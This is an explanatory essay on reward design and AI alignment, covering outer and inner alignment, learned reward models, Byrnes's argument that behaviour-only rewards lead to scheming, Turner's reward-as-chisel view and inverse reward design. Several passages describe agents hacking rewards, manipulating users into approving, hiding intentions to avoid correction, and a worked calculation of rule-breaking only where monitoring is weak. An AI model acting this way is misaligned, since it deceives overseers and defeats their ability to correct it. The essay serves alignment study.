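An agent may cheat because training rewarded cheating, or because it learned a goal that training didn't reward. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms outer alignment and inner alignment for these two problems. Outer alignment means closing the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intend, while inner alignment means closing the gap between that objective and the goal the trained system pursues.

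Strictly, the inner problem Hubinger and colleagues describe arises only for a "mesa-optimiser", a trained network that searches for plans or actions that score well on some internal objective. Training selects the network for its behaviour, so the internal objective can differ from the reward as long as both lead to the same behaviour during training. They imagine an agent that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze where every door is red. An agent with the objective "reach something red" would earn just as much. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, that agent might head for the red objects, even though the reward was correct.

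### Three failures in one kitchen

Outer alignment covers two different failures, since a designer may not know what they want, or may know but be unable to write it as a reward. The kitchen robot could suffer from either, or from an inner failure:

| Failure | Example | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The designer doesn't know what they want | The owner hasn't decided whether the robot should throw away chipped cups | Deciding |
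| The designer knows but can't encode it | The owner wants cups washed before shelving, but the reward function receives only the current image | Better detectors and a memory |
| The agent learns another goal | The reward is right, but every cup in training was white, and the robot learns to wash white objects | More varied training |

The problems with pixels and memory belong in the second row. A person who can tell a washed cup from an unwashed one, or a good backflip from a bad one, knows what they want well enough to judge the result.

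The boundary with the first row is less clear when people confuse their goals with ways of reaching them. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix the two. In Hungry Thirsty, for example, drinking matters only because a thirsty agent can't eat, but P25's reward function rewarded the agent for not being thirsty even when it was hungry.

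Training can also fail without any of these causes. For example, the Lego arm held on to its brick even though its reward favoured stacking. Leike and colleagues use the term "reward-result gap" for any difference between the reward an agent receives and the one its behaviour appears to maximise. The term covers both stalled training and the inner failures that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

### From small tasks to broad goals

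The argument from badly written rewards to a general alignment problem has four steps:

1. Experts often write wrong rewards even for small tasks.
2. Broad goals, such as running a business or improving someone's health, are harder to write as rewards.
3. Any reward for a broad goal will therefore be wrong in some situations.
4. A capable agent trained on that reward will find those situations and exploit them.

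The driving papers and the Hungry Thirsty study support the first step. Leike and colleagues support the second by pointing out that a more complex task requires the agent to know more about what the user wants. An agent with a web browser can also do more kinds of damage than a robot arm can.

But some of the difficulty might shrink as agents become more capable. Much of the work of writing the block reward was in defining a block, and a network trained on many images already has some representation of one. Leike and colleagues suggest that agents able to do broad real-world tasks may also have learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation, which would make it easier for users to communicate what they want. Visual reward models partly support this, since a designer can now describe a task in a sentence. Yet Robometer gave high scores for opening the wrong drawer, so the designer still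 has to check which concept the network has learned.

The theorem that almost any imperfect reward is hackable supports the third step. It doesn't establish the fourth, which depends on whether training finds a harmful policy and how much harm that policy does. The crude test for red pixels was good enough to teach robots to hang up a cloth in a room with nothing else red in it. Similarly, a reward for seeing blue may work until the agent gets a paintbrush and can paint things blue.

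How accurate a reward must be depends on what the agent can do and how people will use it. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* rejects the requirement that an AI's values be safe to optimise arbitrarily hard. A weaker standard may be enough for an agent with limited power, but people still have to know that the limits hold.

### Learning the reward from users

Leike and colleagues propose learning a reward from users' feedback and then training a policy on that reward. They assume that a model can learn users' intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

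They also give a simple argument that a suitable reward exists. Let H be the set of all histories in which the agent behaves acceptably. If H isn't empty, a reward function can check every few steps whether the history so far is in H, and reward the agent only if it is. This reward can depend on the whole history, so it avoids the limits of a Markov reward. But someone still has to specify H or teach it to a model, and the agent has to learn from the resulting reward.

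Some outcomes are too complicated for a person to judge alone. Leike and colleagues suggest training assistants on easier tasks first and using them to help evaluate the next agent. To judge a novel written by an agent, a person could use assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. If nobody evaluates some aspect of the novel, the agent may get it wrong without losing reward. It is also unclear whether the assistants' mistakes would grow from one round of training to the next.

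Leike and colleagues call exploitation of the learned reward possibly the greatest weakness of their approach. They show results from an Atari experiment in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score according to the model rose while its actual game score collapsed. People can correct such errors by giving feedback during training, provided they notice them. Leike and colleagues present their proposal as a research direction and say explicitly that success isn't guaranteed.

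### Rewards based only on behaviour

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, thinks outer and inner failures are both real and unsolved. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) is his reply to David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers. They had suggested a neural network that combines real-world measurements into a reward and adjusts that reward using the user's feedback. For the goal "improve my fitness", the network might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken.

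Byrnes objects that a capable agent could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. Adding the user's feedback to the reward would give the agent a reason to manipulate or coerce the user into approving. His example of an inner failure is a person who refuses an addictive drug because they have learned to value other things, even though the drug would trigger their brain's reward system. Refusing is good for the person, but a programmer who had written the reward for an agent that behaved this way would find its behaviour hard to predict.

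Designers currently deal with both failures by watching the agent, changing the reward and training again. Byrnes expects this to stop working once an agent can plan around the correction, for example by hiding what it intends to do. On this view, a roughly right reward is acceptable only while people can detect and correct the bad behaviour it causes.

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes criticises rewards that depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Such a reward can't distinguish an agent that doesn't steal from one that steals without leaving evidence, so a penalty for stealing in effect penalises only getting caught.

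Suppose breaking a rule earns 1 point if nobody notices and −5 if somebody does. If the chance of getting caught is p, the average reward is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−5) = 1 − 6p

Breaking the rules earns a positive average reward whenever p, the chance of being caught, is below one in six. If overseers catch 99 per cent of cases in one part of a computer system and 5 per cent in another, the average rewards for breaking the rules are −4.94 in the first part and 0.70 in the second. An agent that can tell the two parts apart can learn to follow the rules only in the first.

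A commenter replied that overseers can be imperfect as long as the agent can't systematically exploit them. In this example, catching one case in five everywhere would make rule-breaking unprofitable. Byrnes answered that his claim is about what an agent would want to do if it were sure it wouldn't get caught, not whether it would ever have the chance. The commenter's argument therefore supports using good monitoring to control behaviour, but it doesn't show that the agent would behave well without monitoring.

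Byrnes thinks the reward should also depend on what the agent is thinking, much as people can feel bad about harm that nobody will discover. *Reward Function Design* (2025) adds that the distinction between outer and inner failures becomes less useful for such rewards, because that distinction assumes the reward is for behaviour. Byrnes has no complete design. Another commenter pointed out that an agent might also learn to fake the signs of what it is thinking, and Byrnes partly agreed.

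His argument is mainly about future agents that learn mostly by reinforcement learning. He considers a language model's apparent kindness some evidence of real kindness, because the model learned much of its behaviour from human writing.

### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner objects to treating the reward as a statement of the agent's goal. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), he compares the reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the finished statue. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat when it lifts its front paws.

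A simple learning rule shows what Turner means. In one common family of algorithms, called policy-gradient methods, each parameter θ of the policy changes after an action a in state s by

change in θ = learning rate × return × (∂/∂θ) log π(a | s)

Suppose a robot has a 50 per cent chance of putting rubbish in a bin, and θ is the logarithm of the odds that it will. If it does so and gets a return of 1, a learning rate of 1 raises θ from 0 to 0.5 and the probability to 62 per cent. The return determines the size of the change, but the update rule doesn't give the robot the goal of getting reward.

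Turner thinks it is a mistake to seek an objective that would be safe for a clever agent to maximise. An agent that cares about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds it will make has a reason to fool the grader, whereas an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't. He notes that nobody has found a safe objective even for making diamonds or copying a strawberry, and he takes this as evidence against the method because the complexity of human values can't explain those failures. He thinks splitting alignment into outer and inner problems adds two difficult and unnecessary requirements: a nearly flawless objective and an agent that cares only about it.

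Even if Turner is right, the reward still has to reinforce the right actions in the situations that come up during training. A robot learned to open the wrong drawer more often, and it didn't have to want reward or search for flaws in Robometer to do so. The problems with pixels and memory would therefore remain, although the reward wouldn't have to be right in every situation an agent could imagine.

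Others dispute how far reward can be separated from an agent's goals. *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites an objection from the writer Gwern that a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms do optimise for reward. The clearest case is an agent that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found that as reinforcement learning went on, a language model increasingly followed hints about what would be rewarded instead of direct instructions. This result doesn't settle whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. *Physics of RL* found, in a mathematical model, that training on more varied tasks makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, because language models already know about reward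 when reinforcement learning begins. He still doesn't expect ordinary training to make reward their main goal.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers can also build an agent to expect mistakes in its reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, interpreted in light of the situations the designer had in mind. In their example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target across grass and dirt but forgets that it might encounter lava.

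The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour she wants in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × expected true return in training)

The expected true return is that of the behaviour the written reward produces, and β measures how well Alice designs rewards. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible true reward.

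Suppose the training map offers two routes, eight cells of dirt or four of grass. Alice writes a reward of −1 for each dirt cell and −3 for each grass cell, so the robot takes the dirt route. If those rewards match what she wants, the dirt route is worth −8 to her and the grass route −12. If her true values are −3 for dirt and −1 for grass, the dirt route is worth −24 and the grass route −4.

For simplicity, suppose Alice chooses between two rewards, one that leads to the dirt route and one that leads to the grass route. With β = 0.1, the probability that she picks the first is 0.60 if the written values are right and 0.12 if the reverse is right. If both possibilities were equally likely beforehand and she picks the first, the written values are 83 per cent likely to be right.

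The training map contains no lava, so what Alice wrote reveals nothing about its value. If −50, 0 and +50 per lava cell were equally likely before, they still are. Now put the robot on a new map where reaching the target is worth 20 points. It can cross four dirt cells and two lava cells, or go around on ten dirt cells:

| Value of each lava cell | Return through lava | Return going around |
|---|---|---|
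| −50 | −84 | 10 |
| 0 | 16 | 10 |
| +50 | 116 | 10 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally gives lava a value of zero and drives through it. Averaging the three possibilities doesn't help, because the average return through lava is also 16. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the plan with the best worst case, which is to go around the lava. The same caution makes the robot avoid unfamiliar cells that are valuable. If the cells were gold worth 50 points each, it would take a route worth 10 points instead of one worth 116. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest having the robot ask the designer in such cases.

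On small grid maps, this method made robots less likely to enter lava. When two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about a new kind of cell, it also led the robot to a target that both sensors recognised. In a harder test, each cell produced 50 numbers instead of a terrain label, and the designer fitted a reward to examples of dirt, grass and target cells. Robots using the method still avoided lava more often than robots that took the reward literally, but the task was much harder when the reward depended on a classifier trained without examples of lava.

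The method can't recover a true reward that is missing from its list of possibilities. The experiments considered only weighted sums of features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a sum would probably not represent the true reward if the terrain were given as raw colour values. If the list contained only rewards for single cells, it couldn't include an instruction to cross the grass only after delivering a parcel. The method also requires solving planning problems, which takes a lot of computation in complex environments.

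The assumption about the designer can fail too. The method treats errors as independent, but many participants in the Hungry Thirsty study made the same kind of mistake. The method also needs a model of the environment the designer had in mind, and the driving papers show that even published descriptions are often incomplete.
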